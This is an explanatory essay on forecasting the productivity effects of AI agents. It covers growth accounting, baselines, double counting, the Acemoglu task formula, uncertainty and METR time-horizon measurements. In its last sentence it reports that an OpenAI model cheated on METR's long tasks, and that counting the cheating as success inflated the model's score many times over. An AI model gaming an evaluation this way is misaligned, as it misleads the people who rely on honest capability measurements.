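# Forecasting the productivity effects of AI agents before the data exist: how projections are built and how they have performed

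## What is being forecast, and against what baseline

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from a given amount of work and other inputs. Over decades it largely determines how fast average incomes can rise, so budget offices, central banks and investors need to forecast its growth. Their forecasts now have to include a guess about the effect of artificial intelligence (AI), and in particular of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. That guess can greatly change budget projections. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that an extra half a percentage point a year of efficiency growth in American business, sustained for 30 years, would leave US federal debt lower by 39 percent of GDP if Congress changed no policies. That is about half the rise in debt that official projections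 show over the period.

Forecasters have very little direct evidence because agents came into wide use only in 2025 and 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes US productivity figures some weeks after each quarter ends and then revises them, sometimes by enough to change their interpretation, as with the figures for the 1990s. The figures also don't separate AI's contribution from other causes of growth. In mid-2026, four Federal Reserve economists reviewed the evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) and judged the effect on aggregate productivity small so far, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all. Forecasters therefore have to rely on assumptions. The first assumptions are about what quantity to forecast and what to compare it with, and they can change the result more than any assumption about the technology.

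### The parts of productivity growth

Labor productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. In a RAND primer, *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, Sytsma (2025) splits labor productivity growth into the sum of three parts. Capital deepening means that workers have more or better equipment, buildings and software for each hour they work. Labor quality rises when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the growth left over once hours, capital and labor quality are accounted for, so it also includes any errors in those terms. Economists treat TFP as the nearest thing to a measure of technical progress.

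The standard growth-accounting identity weights each input by its share of national income:

growth of labor productivity = growth of TFP + (capital share × growth of capital per hour) + (labor share × growth of labor quality)

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of national income and the owners of capital 40 percent. If capital per hour grows by 2 percent a year, labor quality by 0.5 percent and TFP by 1 percent, labor productivity grows by 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.0, or 2.1 percent. If a surge in data-center construction then raises the growth of capital per hour to 3.5 percent, labor productivity growth rises to 2.7 percent with no change in TFP growth, and it falls back to 2.1 percent when the surge ends. Something like this may already be happening. In Sytsma's decomposition, capital deepening contributed about 0.9 percentage points a year from 2023, compared with 0.3 in the 2010s.

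Official figures also leave out part of the investment. When a firm redesigns its work around a new technology and retrains its staff, the national accounts mostly treat the expense as a running cost, so the hours count as input but what they create does not count as output. Measured TFP growth can therefore be too low in a technology's early years and too high later, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Projecting what statisticians will report in 2028 is different from projecting what the economy will be able to produce that year, and forecasters rarely specify which they mean.

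### What an agent changes

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's files, with little human input between steps. A chat assistant answers one message at a time, and the worker decides what to do with each answer and does the rest of the task. In an early study that Sytsma cites, a chat-style assistant raised the number of issues that customer-service staff resolved per hour by 14 percent, but the staff still dealt with every customer.

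If an employee normally takes five hours to write a report, a chat assistant that saves one hour by drafting some passages yields a gain of 20 percent. If an agent writes the whole report and the employee spends half an hour on instructions and half an hour on checking, the gain is 80 percent, less the price of the computing. But if one report in four is so bad that the employee has to start over, the average time is 1 hour plus a quarter of 5 hours, or 2.25 hours, and the gain drops to 55 percent. Reliability and the time spent checking matter far more with an agent than with a chat assistant, whose mistakes a worker usually catches along the way.

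Agents also widen the range of work that AI can affect. Carollo and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which new models complete increasingly long software tasks. And agents shift the balance from augmentation, where a worker does a task faster with AI, toward automation, where the AI does the task itself. Computing then replaces hours of labor, so it matters what the people who worked those hours do next.

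### Which measure

Forecasters can't treat labor productivity and GDP as interchangeable, because GDP also depends on what workers do with the time an agent frees. If an agent frees a thousand hours and the workers find equally useful work, output rises. If they find none, output per hour still rises, but GDP may not change.

Dynan and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI raises TFP growth by one point a year and leaves 6 percent fewer people in work, with extra capital making up for the lost labor. GDP follows the path that TFP alone would give it, but output per worker rises by about 6 percent more than GDP because the same output is divided among fewer people. Reporting output per worker would therefore make this scenario look better than reporting GDP, entirely because of the lost jobs.

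A gain in TFP growth needs its own conversion into GDP growth. In a milder scenario, the same economists add 0.5 points a year to TFP growth in the nonfarm business sector, the private economy excluding farms. That sector makes up about three quarters of GDP, so the direct effect on GDP growth is 0.38 points a year. Higher TFP also makes investment more attractive, and once firms have responded, GDP is about 5 percent higher after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty. In each case that is roughly half a point of extra growth a year, which matches the increase in TFP growth here but need not in general.

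The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes projections for the US Congress, uses another measure of productivity. CBO (2025) divides potential GDP, the most the economy can sustainably produce, by the potential labor force. This gives productivity per worker, which diverges from output per hour whenever average working hours change.

### Levels, growth rates and horizon

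A projection can state the effect of AI as a level ("output will be 7 percent higher") or as a growth rate ("0.7 points a year"). The annual rate equals the final value divided by the starting value, raised to the power of one over the number of years, minus one. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) recommends starting from the level, because people have better intuitions about how rich a country might be than about compound growth. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that pace would make it a hundred times its original size.

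Most people hear 4.7 percent annual growth as modest and a doubling of output in 15 years as dramatic, although the two are equivalent. Moll and Imas add that growth would not jump to its new rate overnight. If it stays at 2 percent for the first five years, it has to average 6.1 percent over the other ten for output to double within the 15 years.

The same calculation turns a one-off gain into a small annual growth rate. A 7 percent rise in the level of productivity, spread over ten years, adds 0.68 points a year to growth. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, and productivity stays 7 percent higher than it would have been. If the extra 0.68 points continued for 30 years, the gain would be 22 percent. A claim such as "AI adds 0.7 points to growth" is therefore close to meaningless unless it states the period.

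The forecast horizon also determines which part of the identity matters most. Over two or three years, the business cycle and data center construction dominate. TFP gains take longer to appear, since firms have to reorganise before a new technology pays off. Sytsma recounts that electric motors reached American factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but productivity growth picked up only in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned the factories around them.

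### The path without AI

The effect of AI on productivity is the difference between actual productivity and what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Forecasters usually use a past average as the baseline for growth without AI, and the choice of average can greatly change the estimated effect. *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the think tank American Action Forum, reports that labor productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 1948. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, gives 1.3 percent for 2013 to 2019 and 2.4 percent since 2022. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2.5 percent a year for the next decade, including the effect of AI. Measured against the 2013 to 2019 average, AI adds 1.2 points a year and leaves productivity 12 percent higher after ten years. With the same forecast,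 AI adds 0.3 points a year and 3 percent after ten years against the average since 1948, or 0.1 points and 1 percent against the average since 2022.

Average past growth is a poor guide for a deeper reason, which is that earlier technologies, such as computers, produced that growth. It isn't obvious that growth would have continued at the same rate without new ones. Dynan and colleagues cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the growth rate of output per person has stayed roughly constant over the past century and a half, even though major new technologies kept arriving. If AI sustains that rate as older sources of growth fade, its effect could be large even though the growth rate would hardly change. CBO allowed for this possibility in its 2026 outlook. According to Quartz's *Trump's tariffs amount to self-inflicted blows that will drag down the economy*, the agency wrote that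 AI might speed up the creation of new products and tasks, or might merely sustain the pace of innovation of the past two decades.

A forecaster can avoid choosing an average by using an official projection, as long as they know what it contains. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2026 to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. Official baselines can also differ widely. According to a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), the White House expects GDP to grow by 3.0 percent a year, while CBO expects 1.8 percent. If each rate held for ten years, GDP would end up 12 percent larger under the White House forecast than under CBO's.

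### Counting AI twice

CBO's baseline already includes some growth from AI. In January, CBO (2026) listed the adoption of generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) among the supports for growth in 2027 and 2028, and the main outlook in February (CBO, 2026) listed it again. Dynan and colleagues report that in the agency's projections, AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in the nonfarm business sector over the coming decade.

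CBO expects TFP to grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year over 30 years, and that forecast already includes 0.1 points a year from AI in the first decade. If a forecaster estimates AI's total effect at 0.5 points a year and adds it to CBO's figure to get 1.6 percent, she counts those 0.1 points twice. Dynan and colleagues also go from 1.1 to 1.6 percent, but they avoid double counting because they define their 0.5 points as an addition to whatever CBO already assumes. The total effect of AI in their scenario is therefore nearer 0.6 points a year in the first decade. Nobody outside CBO can calculate the total for later years, because CBO has published no AI figure beyond the first ten.

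Douglas Elmendorf, one of the three economists and CBO's director from 2009 to 2015, told The Center Square, a news service, that he would now project a bigger boost from AI than the agency does. The article mistakenly describes CBO's 0.1 points as coming on top of its 1.1 percent, which would make the baseline 1.2 percent.

Forecasters can also count AI twice through capital. CBO forecasts that business investment will grow 3.9 percent in 2026, largely because of data centers and the equipment inside them (Bove, 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). A forecaster who subtracts the 0.1 points of TFP and then adds an allowance for AI-driven capital deepening still counts the data centers twice.

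Extrapolating from the last few years carries a similar risk, though the size of the risk depends on why productivity picked up. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly predates the spread of generative AI, in which case it belongs in the baseline without AI. If they are wrong, the trend already includes part of the AI effect.

The size of the correction depends on which edition of the baseline a forecaster uses. The February outlook reflects economic developments up to 3 December 2025. In October 2026 CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, said that the agency had detected a rise in TFP growth and that its next forecast, due early in 2027, would incorporate its views on AI and show stronger growth (Ma 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*). Subtracting 0.1 points from the 2027 forecast will probably be too little.

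### Headline numbers on one scale

Forecasts that look unrelated often turn out to be the same once their measure, period and baseline are clear. Bove reported that CBO expects AI to make output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would otherwise have been, a gain potentially worth several hundred billion dollars. Dynan and colleagues give the same forecast as an extra 0.1 percentage points of TFP growth a year. The two figures are in proportion, since in Dynan and colleagues' own scenario, five times the boost to TFP growth raises GDP by 5 percent after ten years.

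The table below converts several numbers to a common basis. Where a source gives only a total growth rate, the table assumes growth of 2 percent a year without AI.

| Number as published | Source | Gain in GDP growth, points a year | Gain in the level of GDP after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 percent higher by 2036 | CBO, in Bove | 0.1 | 1 percent |
| TFP growth up by 0.5 points a year | Dynan and colleagues | about 0.5, on top of CBO's 0.1 | 5 percent |
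| GDP growth of 4 to 5 percent a year | Moll and Imas | 2 to 3 | 21 to 34 percent |
| GDP growth of 10 to 15 percent a year | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in Moll and Imas | 8 to 13 | 113 to 232 percent |

The second and third rows could both be reported as "5 percent", but one figure is the whole gain after a decade and the other is a single year's growth. Repeated for ten years, that growth would leave the economy a third larger than it would have been without AI. Moll and Imas also call their 4 to 5 percent a "baseline", meaning a reasonable expectation with AI included, whereas CBO uses the word for a projection under current law. Neither is the path without AI, so subtracting one from the other does not give the effect of AI.

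## The task formula behind most projections

Most estimates of what AI will add to productivity come from multiplying four numbers:

gain in TFP = affected share × adoption share × gain per task × labor share

The affected share is the part of the economy's work, weighted by cost, that AI could speed up or take over. The adoption share is the fraction of that work that firms do with AI by the end of the period. The gain per task is the fall in labor cost when firms use AI, and the labor share is the part of a task's cost that goes to workers. Multiplying these four terms gives a one-off rise in the level of TFP, which forecasters divide by the number of years to get an annual rate.

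Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the formula standard with a working paper in spring 2024. In the published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. In June 2024, Aghion and Bunel (2024) put different numbers into the same formula in *AI and Growth* and got 6.8 percent.

### From a cheaper task to a more productive economy

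In Acemoglu's calculation, $20 of every $100 the US economy spends on production goes to tasks that AI could do or speed up. Firms find AI worth using in 23 percent of that work, or $4.60. Labor makes up 53.5 percent of the cost of those tasks, or $2.46, and AI cuts that labor cost by 27 percent, which saves 66 cents. The economy can then produce the same output for $99.34, so its productivity is about 0.66 percent higher.

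The last step, from a saving in some tasks to the productivity of the whole economy, is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. Write s₁ for the share of total spending that goes on task 1 and π₁ for the percentage fall in its cost, and so on for every other task. Then

growth of TFP ≈ s₁π₁ + s₂π₂ + s₃π₃ + …

If AI lowers costs by an average of π in the tasks where firms use it, the sum is π times the combined spending share of those tasks. That share is the affected share times the adoption share. The saving π is the gain per task times the labor share, because AI saves workers' time but doesn't reduce other costs, such as office rent. Substituting both gives the four-term formula.

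Hulten showed that a forecaster can ignore who supplies whom, as long as she weights each industry by its sales divided by GDP. The theorem is surprising because firms buy from one another, so the effect of a cheaper task might seem to depend on those links. The weights add up to more than one because a steelmaker's sales are counted again in the sales of the carmaker that buys its steel.

### When the theorem holds

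Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, because it uses spending shares from before the change. If a task accounts for 10 percent of spending and its cost falls by 2 percent, productivity rises by 0.2 percent however buyers react. If its cost halves, the formula gives 5 percent, but the true gain depends on how buyers react. Productivity rises by 5.3 percent if they keep buying the same quantities, and by 7.2 percent if they keep spending the same share of their budget on the task. If they shift toward it strongly, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, productivity rises by 10 percent. The formula is probably accurate enough for a chat assistant that saves a fifth of the time on a task, but it isn't for an agent that saves four fifths.

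Prices also have to reflect costs, because the theorem uses spending on an activity to measure its value. A firm with a lot of market power can distort that measure by charging far more than its costs. And the workers whose time AI frees have to find equally productive work.

Another problem is that a percentage gain in output per hour is larger than the resulting percentage saving in labor cost. A worker who completes 25 percent more per hour needs 20 percent less time per unit (1 − 1/1.25), so labor cost per unit falls by 20 percent. Doubling output per hour saves 50 percent. Strictly, the saving should also be net of the cost of running the AI, which matters more for agents than for chat assistants because agents use far more computing.

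### Two answers from one formula

The MIT Stone Center, a research center on inequality and work, shows the two sets of inputs side by side in an online calculator, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Readers can replace any input with their own, and the calculator now also includes the 2026 scenarios of Anton Korinek and co-authors. The table takes its inputs from the calculator and adds the share of the gap that comes from each input.

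| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected share | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 47 percent |
| Adoption share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 33 percent |
| Gain per task | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 17 percent |
| Labor share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 3 percent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | 10.3 | 100 percent |

The last column uses logarithms because the inputs multiply. In percentage points, each input's contribution to the gap depends on the order in which the inputs change. Tripling the affected share adds 1.3 points if it comes first and 4.6 points if it comes last. The logarithms of the four ratios add up, so each input's contribution is the same in any order.

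**Affected share.** The choice of affected share accounts for nearly half the gap. Acemoglu relies on Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who counted work as exposed if a language model could significantly reduce the time it takes. Their exposed tasks make up 19.9 percent of GDP. Aghion and Bunel cite a similar study that found 18.5 percent in advanced countries, but their main estimate uses 60 percent, from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023). Pizzinelli and colleagues looked at the abilities jobs require rather than at individual tasks, and found 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for the United Kingdom. Their figure is a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the share of GDP is about the same. A larger worry is that a job can require abilities AI has without AI saving any time in it. So the 60 percent is closer to a ceiling on what AI might affect than to the share the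 formula needs.

**Adoption share.** Both papers start from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who estimated that at current costs US firms would find it worth automating only 23 percent of the tasks that computer vision (AI that interprets images) could do. Acemoglu uses that number for all of AI. Aghion and Bunel object that keeping it constant for ten years means assuming that AI gets no cheaper, and that language models may differ from computer vision. In Svanberg's scenarios, the share rises to about 50 percent after ten years if computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, and to about 80 percent if they halve every year. Aghion and Bunel choose 50 percent because an earlier estimate found that computing costs were falling by 22 percent a year.

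I think they have the better argument on costs, but neither number measures adoption. Svanberg's 23 percent is the share of tasks in which AI would pay for itself, and firms often take years to adopt a technology that would.

**Gain per task.** Acemoglu averages the productivity gains from AI in two 2023 experiments, 40 percent in professional writing and analysis and 14 percent in the customer-service study, to get 27 percent. Aghion and Bunel make two changes and get 40 percent. They replace the 14 percent, which was the effect in the first month, with the 25 percent that the same staff reached later, and they add a study that found a gain of 55.8 percent for programmers. Acemoglu had left out the programming study because he considered its task too narrow. Without it, Aghion and Bunel's average would be 32.5 percent.

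The **labor share** explains almost none of the gap, but it explains why people quote Acemoglu's result as both 0.71 and 0.66 percent. The April 2024 working paper gave 0.71 percent, which the formula yields with a labor share of 0.57. With a labor share of 0.535, it yields 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel used the earlier 0.57, and commentators were still citing 0.71 percent in 2026.

Neither figure is a forecast for GDP. Allowing for the extra investment that higher TFP brings, Acemoglu expects GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher after ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

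The experiments behind these inputs tested chat assistants and coding tools from 2023 or earlier, and the exposure ratings reflect what people in 2023 thought language models could do. Newer estimates exist, including Anthropic's, which are based on conversations with its own models. Someone building a projection today can reuse the formula but should replace every number in it except perhaps the labor share.

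Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate that doesn't use tasks. They assumed that AI would raise productivity growth as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year) or as much as computers did in the United States after 1995 (from 1.4 to 2.2 percent), which gives an increase of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year. These figures are for labor productivity, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.68 points a year of TFP growth from the formula.

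### Other projections in the same frame

Economists at Goldman Sachs made the best-known early projection. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for ten years. They used a US government database that breaks occupations into 39 work activities, and classed 13 of these as open to automation. They also assumed that AI could handle tasks up to difficulty 4 on a scale of 7, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. On these assumptions, AI could do about a quarter of current work.

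Their affected share, a quarter, is close to Acemoglu's fifth, so it can't explain why their result is so much higher. Without the labor share, the formula gives the long-run gain in labor productivity, after investment has caught up. Growth of 1.5 points a year compounds to 16 percent over ten years. To produce that gain with an affected share of 25 percent, adoption share times gain per task would have to be 0.64, compared with 0.20 for Aghion and Bunel and 0.06 for Acemoglu. Even if every firm used AI for all the affected work, AI would have to save almost two thirds of that labor.

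The Goldman Sachs economists used a different method. For workers whose jobs AI could only partly do, they took the gain from academic studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, in which worker productivity typically grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. They then added the savings from displacing 7 percent of workers and the output of those workers in new jobs. The studies may overstate the effect, since firms that adopt a new technology early are often growing faster already.

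Their ten years also start only when about half of all businesses use generative AI, and they gave no date for that. People who quote the 1.5 points as a forecast for the next decade omit this condition. In Goldman Sachs' later article *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, the same economists keep the 1.5 points but expect AI to add only 0.4 points to US GDP growth by 2034. The second figure is lower mainly to avoid double counting, since their ordinary forecasts already include gains from new technology.

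McKinsey, a consulting firm, got a much lower range in the same year, although it started from a much larger share of work. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) estimates that generative AI and other existing technologies could in theory automate 60 to 70 percent of working time. Yet it estimates that generative AI alone would raise labor productivity by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year through 2040. Slow adoption keeps this estimate low, as automation reaches half of today's work activities somewhere between 2030 and 2060 in McKinsey's scenarios. The result also depends on how well workers use the time they save. The report's larger range, 0.5 to 3.4 points a year, covers all automation technologies together.

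The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, builds its projection industry by industry. In *Miracle or Myth?* (2024), Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth over ten years, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. They combined the gain per task, each industry's exposure to AI and the speed at which firms adopt it, then ran the results through a model in which industries buy from one another. These supplier links raise the total because a cheaper accounting service, for example, also lowers the costs of the construction firm that buys it.

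Their estimates have since risen. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) drew on their own work and related studies to estimate a gain of 0.3 to 0.7 points in annual US TFP growth. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) used 65 US industries and estimated a gain of up to 0.9 points.

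The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, published its projection in September 2025. According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), a compilation of 14 forecasts, the projection assumes that about 40 percent of GDP is exposed, that firms eventually automate 23 percent of the exposed tasks, and that the labor saving starts at 25 percent and grows to 40 percent. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.23 by 0.40 gives 3.7 percent, the gain that Penn Wharton projects for 2075. The calculation has no separate labor share, apparently because Penn Wharton treats the exposed share of labor income as the exposed share of GDP. The projected gain for 2035 is only 1.5 percent, because adoption takes time and the saving has not yet reached 40 percent.

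The next table gives all six projections in percentage points of annual TFP growth. The Goldman Sachs and McKinsey figures are their labor productivity projections divided by 1.5, roughly the ratio between the OECD's two ranges.

| Projection | Published figure | TFP growth, points a year | TFP level after ten years | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP up 0.66 percent in ten years | 0.07 | 0.7 percent higher | Low affected and adoption shares |
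| Penn Wharton, in Cunningham | Productivity up 1.5 percent by 2035 | 0.15 | 1.5 percent higher | Slow adoption, with a ceiling of 23 percent |
| McKinsey | Labor productivity growth of 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year to 2040 | 0.07 to 0.4 | 0.7 to 4 percent higher | Pace of adoption and use of freed time |
| *Miracle or Myth?* | TFP growth up 0.25 to 0.6 points a year | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 6 percent higher | Adoption, plus links between industries |
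| Aghion and Bunel | TFP growth up 0.68 points a year | 0.68 | 7 percent higher | High affected share |
| Hatzius and colleagues | Labor productivity growth up 1.5 points a year | 1.0 | 10 percent higher | High gains per worker and wide adoption |

Many forecasts share the same sources, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Acemoglu's estimate, Penn Wharton's and one that IMF economists made for Europe all use the 23 percent from the computer-vision study. According to Cunningham, economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. That essay uses an even simpler version of the formula. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and they account for 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent. This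 calculation assumes complete adoption and leaves out the labor share.

### Objections and replies

The formula counts only savings on work that the economy already does, so it leaves out new occupations and drugs that nobody could have discovered without AI. Yet Hatzius and colleagues cite research showing that 60 percent of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it omits such gains. They argue that AI could raise the growth rate permanently if it speeds up the discovery of ideas, whereas savings on existing tasks raise it only until firms have finished adopting AI. They don't estimate the size of this effect, and they note that a list of millions of possible new materials is of little use until someone has tested them in a laboratory.

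Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed an extra percentage point of growth a year. Acemoglu said of the new tasks, in an interview with MIT's news service, ["I don't think we know those yet."](S15)

Acemoglu also warns that some of the new tasks could do more harm than good. Forecasters who leave out new products in effect assume they are worth nothing, which is surely wrong, but no forecaster has a measured value to use instead.

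Another objection is that the inputs describe AI as it was when researchers measured it, while the models keep improving. Acemoglu replies that the early measurements overstate AI's benefits because they come from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Diagnosing a patient's cough or hiring the right person depends on context, and people can't immediately tell whether the result was good. His estimate falls below 0.53 percent when he allows for such tasks. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) contrasts this with Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuous scale, and that AI can do harder tasks as developers add computing power and data. METR has found that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks, which fits Korinek's view better. In May 2026 AI Frontiers still judged the skeptics to be ahead, mainly because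 adoption was slow and wages had not shifted as wide automation would imply. That evidence concerns the adoption share more than what AI can do.

Assuming fixed spending shares probably makes the estimates too high. If AI makes software and legal advice much cheaper but hardly changes nursing, people will tend to spend a growing share of their income on nursing, where productivity barely rises. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The OECD's model allows for it, and Filippucci and colleagues found that uneven gains across industries could limit aggregate growth.

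Market power could also reduce the gains. Cœuré (2024), speaking as an official of France's competition authority in *“The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI” by Daron Acemoglu*, called Acemoglu's estimate reasonable and conservative but considered what could make it too high. A few large technology companies control much of the data, computing power and cloud services that AI developers need, and they could slow adoption by making it expensive for customers to switch providers. Aghion and Bunel share this worry but leave it out of their 0.68-point estimate.

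### How uncertainty multiplies

Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that each of the four inputs is right to within a factor of 1.5. If all four are too low by that much, the result is too low by a factor of 5.1 (1.5 to the fourth power). If the errors are independent, some cancel, and the 90 percent range for the result is a factor of 2.25 either way. A forecast of 0.5 points a year then has a 90 percent range of 0.22 to 1.1 points.

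Aghion and Bunel give ranges for three of their inputs: 0.185 to 0.68 for the affected share, 0.23 to 0.8 for adoption and 0.27 to 0.4 for the gain per task. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.07 points a year and multiplying the high ends gives 1.24, a nineteenfold difference. Each extreme requires all three inputs to be wrong in the same direction. If the three ranges are 90 percent ranges and the errors are independent and symmetric in logarithms, the 90 percent range for the result is 0.11 to 0.72 points a year, with a midpoint of 0.28.

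Their headline figure, 0.68, is near the top of that range. They call it a median, but it is the product of their three preferred inputs, two of which are at or near the top of their ranges. Even if every value in each range were equally likely, only about one combination in eight would give more than 0.68.

Hatzius and colleagues changed their assumptions one at a time and got estimates from 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points a year of added productivity growth. Assuming the weakest AI gave the 0.3, and spreading the gains over 30 years instead of ten cut the result to a third. Combining the two would give about 0.1. Hémous (2025) likewise stresses that the result depends heavily on the speed of diffusion and on AI's role in innovation, in *David Hémous discussion of: The simple macroeconomics of AI*.

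The errors in the three inputs are correlated. A better model affects a larger share of tasks, is worth using on more of them and saves more time on each, so all three inputs rise together and the true range is wider than the calculation with independent errors suggests. But firms start with the tasks where AI helps most, so the average gain falls as they extend it to less suitable work. A forecaster who chooses a broad measure of affected work should therefore expect a smaller average gain per task, yet Aghion and Bunel combine the broad measure with the larger gain.

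## What agents can do and how much time they save

The affected share and the gain per task depend more directly on the technology than the task formula's other inputs, so a projection for agents needs new values for both. Forecasters can estimate the affected share by asking people to rate which tasks AI could do, looking at which tasks people already do with AI, or extrapolating the length of the tasks that agents can finish.

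### How much work agents could affect

Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings Acemoglu used, had raters separate tasks that a language model could speed up by itself from tasks that it could speed up with extra software around it. The ratings therefore give a range, and agents belong toward the upper end because an agent is a language model with software around it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers most of that range with three scenarios, in which AI affects 20, 30 or 50 percent of the economy's tasks in 2030. It caps the figure at 62 percent, the share of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, because its model leaves out robots and physical work.

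The people who did the rating knew language models well but had little experience of most of the jobs. Korinek and colleagues avoid that problem by starting from observed use of AI. Two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, scored each occupation by the share of working time spent on tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at work. A task counts half if Claude only assists with it. The score averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations and 1 percent in all others, or 14 percent across the whole economy in mid-2026.

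An affected share of 14 percent is probably too low as a measure of what AI can already do. The data are from late 2025 and cover only one company's assistant, and tasks that people rarely bring to Claude count as zero even if agents could do them well. Observed use depends on adoption as well as ability, so a forecaster who keeps that share at 14 percent until 2035 and then multiplies it by an adoption share counts slow adoption twice.

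Forecasts also depend on whether the forecaster counts tasks or hours. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that in 49 percent of jobs people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. They then weighted each task by the time it takes and by how often Claude succeeds at it, which changed the ranking of jobs. Claude handles only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them, entering data from documents, takes up most of their day. It helps with half of microbiologists' tasks, but not with the laboratory work that takes up most of their day.

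### The length of task an agent can finish

Ratings and usage data describe a single moment. To judge how fast the affected share might grow, forecasters often turn to the time horizon, a measure from METR, the organisation that tests AI systems. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

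probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a human expert needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the time horizon. When t equals H, the agent succeeds half the time.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Few firms would accept a success rate of 50 percent, and the horizon is much shorter at higher rates. If b is 1, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours succeeds 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks and 95 percent of the time on 38-minute tasks.

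In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023 and about every 197 days since 2019. On METR's older and smaller set of tasks, the estimate for the period since 2023 had been 165 days. Projected over three years, doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 330, and doubling every 197 days multiplies it by about 48. A 12-hour horizon would grow to tasks that take a person two working years at the faster rate, or a little over three months at the slower rate.

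Forecasts for a single year have gone wrong too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. METR soon estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. In March Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Opus 4.6 estimate is uncertain, though, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

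The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models can't do. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it now calls any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Scoring rules can change the results far more. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

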